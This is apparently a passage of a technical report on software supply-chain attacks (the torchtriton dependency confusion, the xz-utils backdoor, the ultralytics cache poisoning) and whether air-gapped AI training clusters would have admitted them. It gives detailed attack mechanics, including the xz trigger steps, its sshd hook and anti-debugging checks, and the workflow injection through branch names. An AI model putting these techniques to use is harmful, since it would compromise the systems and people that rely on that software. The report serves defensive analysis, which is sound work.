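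PyTorch learned of the package at about 16:40 GMT on 30 December. It renamed the library, removed every nightly package that depended on the old name, and asked PyPI to delete the malicious version and hand over the name. Ducklin reports that PyPI was already serving an empty package by 08:38 that morning and credits PyTorch with the change. The two times conflict unless someone other than PyTorch, possibly the uploader, made the replacement. In the February 2023 forum thread *Triton installation and requires grad mismatch*, a user quotes PyTorch's torch.compile page as still recommending the old package name with --extra-index-url.

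### Two staging hosts

Suppose two AI developers each run an isolated cluster and update PyTorch's nightly build during the attack, while version 3.0.0 is on PyPI.

The first developer's staging host runs "pip download" for the package torch, with PyTorch's nightly index added through --extra-index-url. This command saves packages without installing them, but it selects them with the same code as an ordinary installation, as pip's *Finding and choosing files (index and PackageFinder)* describes. Because torch requires torchtriton, pip looks for it too, finds candidates on both indexes, and downloads 3.0.0 from PyPI. The operators scan the folder for known malware, record a hash for every file, and carry everything across the air gap. The hashes match inside the network, and an engineer who installs torch from the internal server gets the malicious torchtriton with it.

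The second developer's staging host downloads files from PyTorch's index using a fixed list of exact file names and hashes instead of resolving dependencies. The operators compiled this list from that index alone, and it includes torchtriton 2.0.0+d54c04abe2. Torchtriton is not on their separate list of libraries from PyPI, so the host never requests a package of that name from PyPI and the malicious file does not reach the air-gapped network.

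Both sites have an air gap and check hashes at the border, but they differ in how they turned the name "torchtriton" into a particular file. The first site chose the file before it recorded any hash. Reusing a hash list from before the attack would have protected it, because the hash of 3.0.0 would not have been on the list. But the site was updating, so it generated new hashes from whatever pip had selected. Stufft (2023) objects to relying on hashes alone for the same reason in *PEP 708*, a proposal to prevent dependency confusion in Python. Hashes move the problem to whichever tool creates the list, and people rarely check that tool's choices.

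The second developer could still recreate the fault inside the network. Suppose its administrators also keep a full copy of PyPI there and, for engineers' convenience, combine the two sources into one internal repository with a single address. The repository's page for torchtriton then lists both PyTorch's 2.0.0 build and PyPI's 3.0.0, and pip picks 3.0.0.

CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise* suggests the usual fix, which is to replace `--extra-index-url` with `--index-url` so that pip uses only one index. That would not help here, because engineers at this site already use a single index, which the server makes by merging the others. An installer that refuses to mix indexes would not help either, since it would also find only one. Stufft therefore advises operators of private repositories to copy the public packages they need, taking care that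 no public project merges with a private one. The administrators could keep PyTorch's packages in a separate internal index, or block PyPI's version of any name that PyTorch supplies.

### Admission, execution and effect under policies A to D

Under policy A, a site that copied all of PyPI during the exposure window would have admitted the malicious package, even if none of its engineers used PyTorch. The package could have sat unused on the internal server if the site kept separate indexes and had a rule tying torchtriton to PyTorch's index. If the site had merged the indexes into one repository, the next engineer to install a PyTorch nightly build would have installed the malicious package with it.

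Policy B separates the two staging hosts. An approver at the first site would have seen a familiar name with a valid hash. The two signs of the substitution were the missing label in the version number and the file's origin on PyPI. A lock file that recorded only names, versions and hashes would not have shown where the file came from.

Whether Policy C works depends on the length of the delay. A seven-day delay would have kept the file out, because PyTorch exposed it within five days. A three-day delay, which is PyPI's example, might have failed if a version high enough for the installer to choose had been public since 25 December. Delays also suit nightly builds poorly, since people use them to get yesterday's code. A site that exempts torchtriton by name to get fresh builds would also exempt the fake package. Exempting PyTorch's index and keeping the delay for PyPI is safer, and uv allows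 a separate cutoff for each index.

Policy D would have kept the malware out if the operators had built Triton from its official source repository, because the malicious program existed only in the PyPI package. But a build also downloads tools and libraries, often by name from an index, and Stufft notes that hash protection is hard to apply to these. A site that rebuilds its software also has to guard those downloads against dependency confusion.

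Once installed on an isolated cluster, the program would probably have run, because it was made for 64-bit Linux, which most training servers use, and a training job that called Triton would have started it. Published analyses describe none of the elaborate checks that SUNBURST made on its surroundings, so a test that imported the package and watched for strange DNS lookups had a good chance of exposing it.

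On a strictly air-gapped network, the theft would have failed, as SUNBURST would have, because no lookup could have left the network. The credential theft in the 2026 LiteLLM attack also relied on sending data out.

At a site with a connected proxy, the data might have leaked through DNS, as SUNBURST's queries could have. PyTorch says the program used a DNS server called wheezy.io. If the program contacted that server directly, a firewall that let machines use only the site's own DNS server would have blocked the queries.

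At both kinds of site, the staging host was exposed only if an operator imported the package there as a quick test. The attacker would then have received that operator's SSH keys, which might have given access to the systems that prepare files for transfer.

### How Python tools treat multiple indexes in 2026

Pip's --extra-index-url option still works as it did in 2022, though its documentation now warns that using it for packages missing from the main index is unsafe because it allows dependency confusion. If pip cannot reach one of its indexes, it prints only a warning and continues with the others. A staging host whose firewall accidentally blocked PyTorch's index could therefore download a package from PyPI even if PyTorch's index had a higher version.

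Uv, by contrast, searches indexes in order and stops at the first one that has the package, even if a later index has a newer version, according to *Package indexes* in the manual from uv's developer, Astral. It searches PyPI last by default. A user who had added PyTorch's index in uv would have received the real torchtriton. Sarahan calls uv's method "index priority" and pip's "version priority".

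Index priority causes trouble when a trusted index holds old copies of common libraries. Arampatzis's guide *uv* describes a project that needed version 2.4.4 of numpy, a mathematics library, when PyTorch's index had nothing newer than 2.4.3. Uv did not check other indexes for numpy and reported an error. The guide's solution is the "unsafe-best-match" setting, which makes uv behave much like pip and removes the protection for every package in the project. A narrower fix is to mark PyTorch's index as "explicit" and name the packages that should come from it. Uv then takes only those packages from PyTorch's index and everything else from PyPI. Pipenv, another tool for managing Python packages, also ties packages to named indexes.

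Python's developers have not agreed on a common rule. Under Stufft's proposal, an installer would stop with an error when it finds the same name on several indexes, unless the indexes declare that they carry the same project or the user has chosen between them. The proposal has been provisionally accepted, but final approval requires working implementations in PyPI, at least one other repository, and pip. Stufft rejected a fixed order of indexes, partly because a wrong order fails silently. In a draft proposal, Sarahan asks for that rejection to be reconsidered, but the draft would not require any installer to change. Operators of a staging host therefore have to specify which index supplies each package, including dependencies they did not request by name.

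## xz-utils, 2024: a backdoor planted by a trusted maintainer

Almost every Linux distribution includes xz-utils, a free set of compression tools, and its library liblzma. In February and March 2024, a project maintainer using the name Jia Tan released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which contained a backdoor. On some distributions, the backdoor gave its owner control of sshd, the program that accepts remote logins over SSH. Administrators manage most Linux servers over SSH, including those in training clusters.

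The precautions that would have kept out the fake torchtriton would not have stopped the xz-utils backdoor. An operator who specified the right source and checked the maintainer's signature would still have received it, because the maintainer who signed the release was the attacker.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin and others designed the xz file format between 2005 and 2008, and in 2021 Collin was still maintaining xz-utils as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses public emails and code changes to reconstruct how Jia Tan became a co-maintainer.

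Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch in October 2021 and more over the following months. In April 2022, an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that patches spent years on the mailing list, although Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's. A second account, Dennis Ens, joined the complaints the next month. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Ens then suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. About a week later, Collin called Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer.

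Many of these accounts used email addresses that appear nowhere else on the internet, even in data breaches. The attacker probably created the accounts to pressure Collin.

By December 2022, Jia Tan could change the project's code directly, and they published their first release, 5.4.2, in March 2023. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) reports that Jia Tan took part in code reviews, used the project's move to GitHub to gain control, and gradually took over dealing with the community. The paper finds this pattern very hard to distinguish from an enthusiastic volunteer's work. Anyone vetting the project's maintainers would have seen about two years of useful contributions.

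Some of those contributions helped prepare for the backdoor. In June 2023, an account named Hans Jansen supplied code that used ifunc, a feature the backdoor later relied on, which lets a library choose between versions of a function when a program starts. In July, Jia Tan turned off ifunc when xz-utils ran in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs to find bugs. The stated reason was a conflict with a testing tool, which may have been true. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) suggests another motive. Such services report which parts of a program their tests never reach, and those reports might have revealed a hidden block of code.

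### A trigger in the release archives and a payload in the test files

Like many older C projects, xz-utils publishes its source both as a repository, where developers work on the code, and as a release archive, or "tarball". The archive also contains thousands of lines of build scripts generated by a set of tools called Autotools. Distributions have traditionally built from the archive, and Jia Tan split the backdoor between the archive and the repository.

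The payload went into the repository on 23 February 2024, inside two compressed test files. A compression project needs such files, including deliberately damaged ones. The xz documentation had long said that many of them were handmade and had no source code, so anyone was unlikely to review them closely. Freund (2024) pointed out in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that no test in version 5.6.0 used the new files.

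The trigger was in a build script named build-to-host.m4, which appeared only in the release archives. Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, Collin's own statement on the incident, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both archives and that the trigger was never in the repository. It worked in four steps:

1. While a distribution was preparing to compile xz-utils, the script searched the source folder for a file with a particular marker in it. This led it to the first test file without the script having to mention the file by name.
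2. The script swapped tabs with spaces and hyphens with underscores throughout that file. This repaired the apparently damaged data, which then decompressed into a short program.
3. The short program decompressed the second test file and alternately threw away 1,024 bytes and kept 2,048. After a character substitution and another decompression, the remaining data became a longer program.
4. The longer program checked where it was running. If the conditions were right, it added a precompiled piece of machine code, also hidden in the test data, to liblzma.

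The build inserted the backdoor only on an x86-64 Linux machine, with the GCC compiler and the GNU linker, and only when producing a Debian or RPM package. (RPM is the package format of Fedora, Red Hat and openSUSE.) Freund thought the packaging condition was meant to hinder investigators, since a developer who compiled the same archive by hand would get a clean library.

Jia Tan never had to break into a build server, because each distribution's own machines assembled the backdoor from the files the distribution had downloaded. The SolarWinds attackers, by contrast, had to keep malware running on the vendor's build server.

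### From a compression library into sshd

The standard version of sshd does not use liblzma. Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify it so that it can report its status to systemd, the program that starts and supervises services. The modified sshd loads libsystemd, which at the time loaded liblzma. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS do not make this change, so their sshd never loaded liblzma.

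When sshd starts, Linux loads these libraries and fills in a table of addresses that sshd uses to find outside functions. It then makes the table read-only. The code that chooses between ifunc versions runs before that, while a library can still change the table. At this stage, the backdoor watched for the entry for RSA_public_decrypt, which sshd uses to verify login keys, and replaced the address with that of its own code.

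From then on, sshd ran the attacker's code whenever someone tried to log in with an RSA key. Ordinary users noticed nothing wrong, because the code called the genuine functions for them. Someone with the attacker's private key could run commands on the server without logging in, as Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*. Nobody could use the backdoor without that key, even if they knew how it worked.

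The backdoor also stayed inactive unless the program was running from sshd's usual location, and it looked for debugging tools. It stopped if the TERM environment variable was set, as it usually is for programs started from a terminal, so an investigator who launched sshd by hand would have seen it behave normally.

### How Andres Freund found it

Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed over several weeks that SSH logins on his Debian machines were using a lot of processor time. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, which checks programs for memory faults. He timed a login attempt with a made-up username at 0.299 seconds with the old library and 0.807 seconds with the new one. The login took an extra half-second because the backdoor searched sshd's memory for the functions it needed. Freund at first suspected that someone had compromised Debian's package,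 then traced the code to the xz-utils release.

The attacker had nearly removed one of these clues, the Valgrind errors, which Red Hat's testers began to see on 4 March. Jia Tan published a decoy fix on 8 March and replaced the two test files the next day, claiming that the new ones would be easier for others to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 came out the same day.

The attacker also had reason to hurry, because on 5 March systemd's developers accepted a change that stopped libsystemd from loading liblzma. Once distributions adopted it, the change would have cut the backdoor's route into sshd. Hans Jansen reappeared on 25 March and asked Debian to update to 5.6.1, and Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same on 28 March. Freund warned Debian privately that day and published his findings on 29 March.

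### Which distributions shipped the backdoored versions

The affected releases were development branches or editions that receive new software continuously. Most of the dates come from Debian's *News for package xz-utils*, AhnLab's *XZ Utils Library Security Update Advisory (CVE-2024-3094)* and Fedora Magazine's *CVE-2024-3094*.

| Distribution | Type of release | Dates in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Debian unstable | Newest packages | 26 February to 28 March |
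| Debian testing | Preparation for the next stable edition | 5 to 29 March |
| openSUSE Tumbleweed and MicroOS | Continuously updated | 7 to 28 March |
| Fedora 40 | Pre-release | Early March |
| Fedora Rawhide | Development | Until 29 March |
| Kali Linux | Security testing | 26 to 29 March |

*Debian Security Advisory DSA-5649-1* (Bonaccorso, 2024) also lists a trial version that Debian received on 1 February, three weeks before the malicious test files entered the repository, according to the timeline. Its inclusion may have been a precaution. Red Hat (2024) believed that the injection had failed in the Fedora 40 builds, but Fedora Magazine told users to treat their machines as potentially compromised.

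No stable edition of Debian is known to have contained the backdoor. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, listed Ubuntu, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and Amazon Linux among the distributions that reported being unaffected. They escaped mainly because the backdoor was discovered in time. Fedora 40 was to be the basis for the next major version of Red Hat's commercial system, and Fedora Magazine estimated that a discovery two or three months later would have come too late for that system and several others.

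### What a mirror would have admitted

A mirror of Debian's stable edition would not have contained the backdoor, whether its operators copied everything automatically or reviewed each package. Stable editions keep each package at one version and receive only selected fixes. Debian 12, the stable edition at the time, used xz-utils 5.4.1, the last version Collin released before Jia Tan took over. The air gap made no difference here, because a server on the open internet running Debian 12 would have had the same protection.

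From 5 March, a mirror of Debian testing under policy A, which copies everything, would have admitted version 5.6.0. Policy B would have admitted it too, because an approver would have seen a routine update to a familiar package, with a matching hash and valid signatures from both the maintainer and Debian.

Policy C, the admission delay, would probably also have failed. Debian had already delayed the package by keeping it in unstable for six days before moving it to testing. Version 5.6.0 was public for 34 days before Freund's disclosure, so even a 21-day rule would have admitted it on 16 March. If the operators had counted from the package's arrival in testing, the rule would have admitted it on 26 March, three days before the disclosure. The same rule would have kept out 5.6.1, but only by one day.

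A longer delay would have worked in this case only because Freund investigated a half-second slowdown. Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen, who audited the package in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* (Optimized by Otto), thinks the backdoor would most likely have gone unnoticed for months or years without the slowdown. By then it could have reached the stable editions too.

### Rebuilding from source

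Under policy D, the result would have depended on which source the operators rebuilt from and how they built it.

| Source | Type of build on an x86-64 machine with GCC | Backdoor in liblzma |
|---|---|---|
| Release archive | Debian or RPM package | Yes |
| Release archive | Compiled by hand | No |
| Repository | Either | No |

An isolated site running Debian would most naturally have rebuilt Debian's own package. That package contained the backdoored release archive, so the site would have compiled the backdoor on its own trusted machine. If it had compared its library with Debian's, the two could have matched exactly, because xz-utils builds reproducibly. The match would have been evidence that nobody had tampered with Debian's build, but not that the library was safe.

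Reproducible builds can prevent attacks like this one if the project makes the release archive itself reproducible, as PostgreSQL does. *Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) argues that they prevent such attacks because a user who regenerates the archive from the repository will see that it does not match the published one. For xz-utils, however, the archive and the repository differed for legitimate reasons, so a mismatch would not have proved tampering.

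Kekäläinen's audit found that the archive of the clean version 5.8.1 contains a configuration script of 26,434 lines, another script of more than 11,000, and dozens of smaller files that are not in the repository. The malicious changes to build-to-host.m4 amounted to a few dozen lines in a language that is hard to read even in legitimate code. The altered file gave its revision number as 30, while the genuine copy was at 3. Kekäläinen thinks a very experienced Autotools user might have noticed this, but judges the backdoor "not detectable with reasonable effort". Comparing the archive with the repository would also have exposed only the trigger, because the test files containing the payload were the same in both.

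### Malka's method and its critics

*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) proposes comparing compiled results instead of source files. The operator builds the program once from the release archive and once from the repository. If the archive adds only harmless build scripts, the two resulting libraries should be identical.

Malka is a developer of NixOS, a distribution that had shipped the tainted release. NixOS usually builds from repository snapshots, but it needs xz before the tools for generating build scripts are available, so it relied on the maintainer's archive. Malka proposes building xz again from the repository once those tools are available.

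When Malka tried this with the backdoored version, the two libraries were identical. NixOS does not use Debian or RPM packages, so the backdoor had not been active in either build. Malka then set the variable that the malicious script used to recognise an RPM build, and the libraries differed. The library from the archive was 258 kilobytes, compared with 210 for the other, and contained a function known to belong to the backdoor.

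In a footnote, Malka concedes that the method would have found nothing without this adjustment. The method is still useful to an isolated site if the site uses exactly the same build settings for the comparison as for the packages it installs. A Debian site that did so could have caught the backdoor in March 2024. The packages also have to be reproducible. Malka checked the core of NixOS at 17 points between 2017 and 2023 and found xz reproducible every time, though at 12 of those points one or two other packages were not.

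Critics have questioned how much comparing release archives with the repository would help against a hostile maintainer. One contributor to the Debian mailing list (2024) suggested that an automatic check might have spared Debian, because developers are used to questioning suspicious changes in a repository. Another contributor in the discussion answered that the payload had been in the repository all along. Vincent Bernat, quoted in the Debian mailing list's *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), expected that the attacker would have put the trigger in the repository too if Debian had built from it. The reply was that more developers now build and test from repositories, so more people might have noticed. A participant in the OpenWrt mailing list's *Conclusions from CVE-2024-3094 (libxz disaster)* thought that nothing is safe if the maintainers are hostile.

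On 28 February, Jia Tan sabotaged the repository itself by adding a subtle typo to the build file for CMake, an alternative to Autotools. The typo made the check for Landlock, a Linux feature for restricting what a program can do, always fail. Operators who built xz-utils from the repository with CMake would have avoided the sshd backdoor but lost this protection. Comparing builds would not have revealed the typo, because changes in the repository also go into the next release archive. The critics are therefore right that the method cannot show that a program is safe, but it does force an attacker to put everything in the repository, where at least some people look. In *Long battle*, a reader's comment on Malka's proposal, cen (2025) expects a full system of reproducible builds and independent checks to take at least ten years, and considers malicious source code probably the hardest part.

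Reproducible builds proved more useful after the discovery. Debian's build machines may have been running the backdoored xz, which could then have altered other packages. Cascadian (2024), in *Reproducible Builds for recent Debian security updates*, rebuilt some of those packages and got identical files every time. Patrakov (2024) compared Arch Linux's suspect package with its replacement and found the same machine instructions in both, which suggested that the backdoor had never been active there.

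### Other ways to catch it before transfer

A site could also restrict what its build process can read. The xz trigger depended on the build scripts opening test data, which they have no reason to do when compiling a library. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes a sandbox that isolates the phases of a build from each other, and shows that this keeps the backdoor out of liblzma. The sandbox seems a good fit for policy D because it works even if nobody has understood the malicious script.

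Another approach is to compare the compiled library with the previous version. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), AI models summarised the changes between liblzma 5.4.7 and 5.6.0 and judged whether they were malicious. GPT-5 flagged the backdoor. GPT-5 mini missed it when working from its own summaries but caught it when working from GPT-5's. Both models' training data may have included accounts of the xz backdoor, so the result is weak evidence of how they would handle an unknown one. Much stronger models have come out since.

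Automated testing would have had more trouble. Kokkonis and his co-authors built Lily, a tool that feeds a new release random inputs for ten minutes and looks for unusual requests to the operating system. It caught planted backdoors in 83% of its trials on releases and raised false alarms in 4.3% of trials on clean ones. They did not test it on xz-utils, and they acknowledge that a cryptographic check like the one in xz can keep a backdoor from activating during testing. Random inputs will almost never produce a message that only the holder of a private key can create.

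### What the backdoor could have done inside an air gap

If an isolated cluster had installed the backdoored liblzma from a mirror of Debian testing, the code would have run on every x86-64 server as soon as sshd restarted, since the servers would almost certainly run sshd. Servers with Arm processors would not have been affected, nor would most containers, which share a host's operating system and rarely run their own sshd.

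SUNBURST and the fake torchtriton both had to send data out. The xz backdoor relied on an incoming connection, so a firewall that blocked only outgoing traffic would not have stopped it. A strict air gap would have stopped the attacker, because nobody outside can open a connection to a server inside. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) likewise notes that using the backdoor requires both the key and network access to sshd.

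An insider with the key, such as a contractor allowed to use one machine, could have run commands on every affected server they could reach over SSH, without an account on any of them. Because sshd normally runs with administrator rights, those commands could have deleted model weights or copied them onto the contractor's machine.

A second piece of malware could have played the same role. A malicious Python package, for example, starts with only the permissions of the engineer who runs it, but it could have used the xz backdoor to take over other servers. With no link to its operator, the package would have had to carry the private key or messages prepared with it. Sending in the key would have been a considerable risk, because a defender who found it could have used it against every other machine with the backdoor.

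The danger was much greater at sites with a less strict air gap, such as IBM's cluster, that rely on an internet-connected jump host. If the jump host accepted SSH connections from outside and ran an affected distribution, the attacker could have taken it over and then reached the servers behind it. The staging host would have been another good target, because an intruder there could alter packages after the operators had checked them.

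### Would anyone inside have noticed the delay?

A half-second delay is easy to overlook when a person logs in to a server once or twice a day. It would have been more noticeable in a script that connected to 1,000 servers one after another, which would have taken more than eight minutes longer, though a script that contacted them all at once would have lost only about half a second. Engineers who noticed the slowdown would probably have blamed the network or the update in general.

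Isolated servers also offer fewer chances to spot the extra processor use, because only their own users log in. Machines on the open internet receive constant password-guessing attempts, each of which would have triggered the slow step. The Valgrind errors might have alerted a researcher debugging C code, but Jia Tan had designed version 5.6.1 to remove them.

A deliberate test would have had a better chance of catching this backdoor than of catching SUNBURST, because the slowdown did not depend on an internet connection. On Freund's older machine, sshd took about half a second just to print its help text with the backdoor active, and a hundredth of a second without it. A site that routinely timed its basic services before and after each update could have seen the slowdown on an offline test machine, as long as systemd had started sshd normally.

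After the backdoor became public, an isolated site would still have needed someone to bring in the news and the detection script that Freund published. It would then have had the harder task of finding out whether anybody had already used the backdoor. In a notice about openSUSE, the Government of British Columbia warned that signs of a breach would probably not be detectable on the machine itself, and recommended replacing any credentials an intruder could have taken.

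### Backdoored images still on Docker Hub

In August 2025, the security company Binarly reported that backdoored copies of xz-utils were still available on Docker Hub, a public library of container images. It found the backdoor in 12 Debian images from March 2024 and in images that others had built from them, more than 35 in total. Some were the newest available under their names, including a build of OpenCV, a computer vision library. Binarly checked only a small part of Docker Hub and only Debian-based images, so the true number is probably higher.

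Binarly asked Debian's maintainers to remove the 12 images, but they declined. According to TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images*, the maintainers regard the images as "historical artifacts" that nobody should be using. The practical danger is limited, since an attacker would need the key and a container that runs sshd. But isolated sites are more likely than most to use old images, because every update requires another transfer.

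An admission delay does not block these images, because it holds back only recent files and they are now more than two years old. Hash pinning can make matters worse, since an image approved in March 2024 will always match its recorded hash. Operators need a way to import lists of known malicious files and check both the mirror's existing contents and new arrivals against them.

Version numbers are not reliable enough for this check. Package managers do not normally replace a newer version with an older one, so when Debian withdrew the backdoor, it had to give the clean package a higher number than 5.6.1, and chose 5.6.1+really5.4.5-1. An administrator who searches a mirror for "5.6.1" will find both the backdoored package and its replacement, and could easily delete the wrong one.

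## ultralytics, 2024: a poisoned build cache and a stolen publishing token

Ultralytics is a Python library for computer vision, made by a company of the same name. Developers use its YOLO models to find, label and outline objects in images. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) puts its downloads at 61 million. In December 2024, an attacker got four malicious versions of the library onto PyPI within three days, mainly to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

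The ultralytics attacker got in through the project's automation without ever joining the project, whereas Jia Tan had spent more than a year becoming a maintainer of xz-utils. The project's own build pipeline produced the first two malicious versions, with valid attestations. The attacker uploaded the other two directly, using an API token that the company had failed to revoke.

### How the project published its releases

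Ultralytics kept its source code on GitHub and automated much of its work with GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts called workflows in response to events in a repository. Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* reports 11 workflows that together ran tens of jobs an hour, and suggests that this volume helped the attack go unnoticed.

One workflow built the package and uploaded it to PyPI through Trusted Publishing, using the Python community's standard upload script. The script had begun producing attestations by default three weeks before the attack, when PyPI launched them. Most projects with this setup did not have to change anything to get attestations, according to Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024).

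The publishing workflow also used a build cache. GitHub runs each job on a fresh machine, so a workflow would have to download its tools every time if a cache didn't save them for later runs. In 2024, a workflow that handled contributions from strangers could write to the same cache as the workflow that published releases.

### From a branch name to a malicious release

Anyone with a GitHub account can propose a change to a public project by opening a pull request. Workflows that run on strangers' pull requests usually get no access to the project's secrets. Ultralytics' code-formatting workflow used the pull_request_target trigger, which does give access. It also inserted the contributor's branch name into a command without checking it, so if the name contained a command, the workflow ran that too.

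According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the security researcher Adnan Khan had already reported a flaw of this kind in Ultralytics' shared scripts on 14 August 2024. The company released a fix the same day but reintroduced the flaw ten days later. William Woodruff, who later argued for dependency cooldowns, took this as a sign that Ultralytics had added no checks to keep the flaw from coming back.

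On 4 December, an account named openimbot opened two pull requests with commands in their branch names. The attacker soon deleted the script the commands ran, but GitGuardian recovered a copy (*The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack*). The script was based on a demonstration Khan had published in May. It read access tokens from the workflow's memory and sent them to the attacker, who then used them to put altered files into the cache. GitGuardian notes that the attacker could have changed the repository itself but chose not to. Other developers would have been more likely to notice such a change.

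When the publishing workflow next ran, it restored the poisoned cache, and the attacker's code altered the package during the build. As in the SolarWinds attack, the source code in the repository stayed clean, but this attacker did not need a lasting presence on any machine. Disposable build machines, which SolarWinds adopted after it was attacked, do not protect against this if each new machine loads a shared cache.

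GitHub closed the simplest form of this route in June 2026, when it stopped workflows that outsiders can trigger from writing to the main branch's cache (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). Another route probably remains open, because a project's ordinary workflows can still write to the cache. Khan had warned that a malicious dependency can steal cache credentials when those workflows install it.

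### Four malicious versions in three days

Snyk's timeline gives the following times.

| Version | Available on PyPI (UTC) | Duration | How it reached PyPI | Attestations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51, to 5 December, 09:15 | 12 h 24 min | The project's pipeline | Valid |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 to 13:47 | 1 h | The project's pipeline | Valid |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 to 10:08 | 8 h 27 min | Leftover API token | None |
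| 8.3.46 | 7 December, 02:27 to 10:09 | 7 h 42 min | Leftover API token | None |

Versions 8.3.43 and 8.3.44 were clean. Because the last two malicious versions were available at overlapping times, PyPI offered at least one malicious version for about 22 hours in total.

Users noticed the first version because mining takes a lot of processing power. Google Colab, a service for running Python code on Google's computers, automatically looks for mining and suspended some users' accounts. The first complaint about a suspension came at 23:46 on 4 December, about three hours after the release. At 05:34 the next morning, a user reported that the package on PyPI did not match the code on GitHub. At 07:50, another reported a processor running at 100%. A payload that quietly stole data would not have caused the suspensions or the heavy load, though someone could still have found the mismatch.

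Ultralytics then tried to release a clean version, but it used the same pipeline and the same poisoned cache. The result was 8.3.42.

The second round was possible because the company had not replaced its credentials. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the publishing workflow still had access to an API token, perhaps left over from before the project adopted Trusted Publishing. The project no longer needed the token, but PyPI accepts a token until it is revoked. The attacker used it about 36 hours after 8.3.42 was removed. Khan publicly identified both new versions as malicious at 04:00 on 7 December, but they stayed on PyPI for another six hours.

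In *GitHub Actions security in Python packages*, Nesbitt (2026) examined about 56,000 repositories that use the standard upload script and found that some 44,000 still stored a leftover or long-lived token. A project that adopts Trusted Publishing but keeps its old token gains little protection, because a thief can still use that token.

### Which versions an attestation check would have refused

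Glenn Jocher, Ultralytics' chief executive, said the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) reports Woodruff's objection that nothing had been bypassed. The pipeline had produced valid attestations for the first two versions, and PyPI had verified them.

Woodruff was right. The attestations correctly recorded that Ultralytics' publishing workflow had uploaded the files, but they contained no information about the cache's contents. Khan pointed out that people who install a package can read the definition of the workflow that built it and look for risky steps, but they cannot inspect the workflow's cache.

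Attestations that record the exact source code would not have helped either. Khan (2024), in *Cacheract*, used a poisoned cache to build a test package under an equivalent attestation system for JavaScript. The package contained a file that was not in the version of the source code listed in its public record.

The attestations showed investigators that the first two versions had come through the normal workflow, so the malicious code had to be either in the repository or added during the build. The last two versions had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository, which pointed to a stolen token.

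Whether an automatic check would have stopped any of the four versions depends on its rule for packages without attestations.

| Rule | 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse only invalid attestations | Admits | Admits |
| Also refuse a release without attestations if earlier releases had them | Admits | Refuses |
| Refuse every package without attestations | Admits | Refuses |

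The strictest rule was not practical in 2024. According to Gooding, only 9% of the 360 most downloaded packages had attestations for their latest release. The middle rule gives the same protection in this case and can work once a package has one attested release. It would have refused half of the malicious versions but accepted the first one and the supposed fix. In 2026, attackers again published malware with valid provenance.

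### Do installers check attestations in 2026?

Neither pip nor uv checks attestations when installing a package, according to the *Python Developer Tooling Handbook*, an online guide. Trail of Bits, a security company that helped build PyPI's attestation system, has been working on a way to add these checks to pip through plugins but has not released it. The highlights of pip 26.2 in PyPA's *Announcement* (2026) include wider support for filtering packages by upload date but do not mention attestations.

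The problem goes beyond Python. *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026) tested whether 25 package managers would detect a package that a compromised repository had altered. Only two verified the integrity of everything they downloaded.

PyPI (2026) added a security tab to its project pages in November, which makes attestations easier to find and shows warnings for releases whose attestations look unusual. One of these warnings, "Loss of Provenance", fits the pattern of 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. But nobody sees these pages when a staging host downloads packages automatically. Python's new lock file format, pylock.toml, is more useful there because it can record the publisher of each package. A reviewer who compares the new lock file with the old one can see if the publisher's details have disappeared.

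An isolated site can also check packages itself. The pypi-attestations tool verifies a downloaded file against the repository it should have come from, although its makers describe it as experimental. It is best run on the staging host, before anything crosses the air gap. Pulp's *Attestation Hosting (PEP 740)* describes mirror software that can copy attestations along with the packages, so administrators inside the isolated network could repeat the check.

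*Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) notes that a project may add an attestation after it uploads the file. A staging host that finds no attestation on a new release should therefore hold the file and check again later.

### Would the four policies have admitted it?

Under policy A, which copies everything automatically, the outcome would have depended on when the copy ran. A mirror that synchronised hourly would have picked up at least three of the four versions, while a weekly one would more likely have missed them all. A connected proxy would have been much more exposed. Version 8.3.45 sent data to a public web service, where Schulz and colleagues read the records. The first data arrived 51 seconds after the release, and the Linux address reached its limit of 100 requests 43 seconds later. Of those requests, 44 came from GitHub Actions, where automated jobs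 were evidently installing the newest version as soon as it appeared.

Under policy B, the malware would have got in only if an approver had chosen one of these versions within hours of its release. The pinned hash would then have matched. Comparing the wheel with the GitHub repository would have caught the malware, and would have been much easier than for xz-utils, because the ultralytics wheel contains ordinary Python files that should be the same as those in the repository.

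Policy C would have kept out all four versions, even with a one-day delay, because the malware was conspicuous and many people outside installed it immediately. Operators need to count the delay from the upload of each file. *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks* (Schütze, 2026) points out that PyPI lets a project add files to a release for 14 days. Someone with a stolen token could add a malicious file to a version that is ten days old, and a seven-day rule based on the version's date would let it in.

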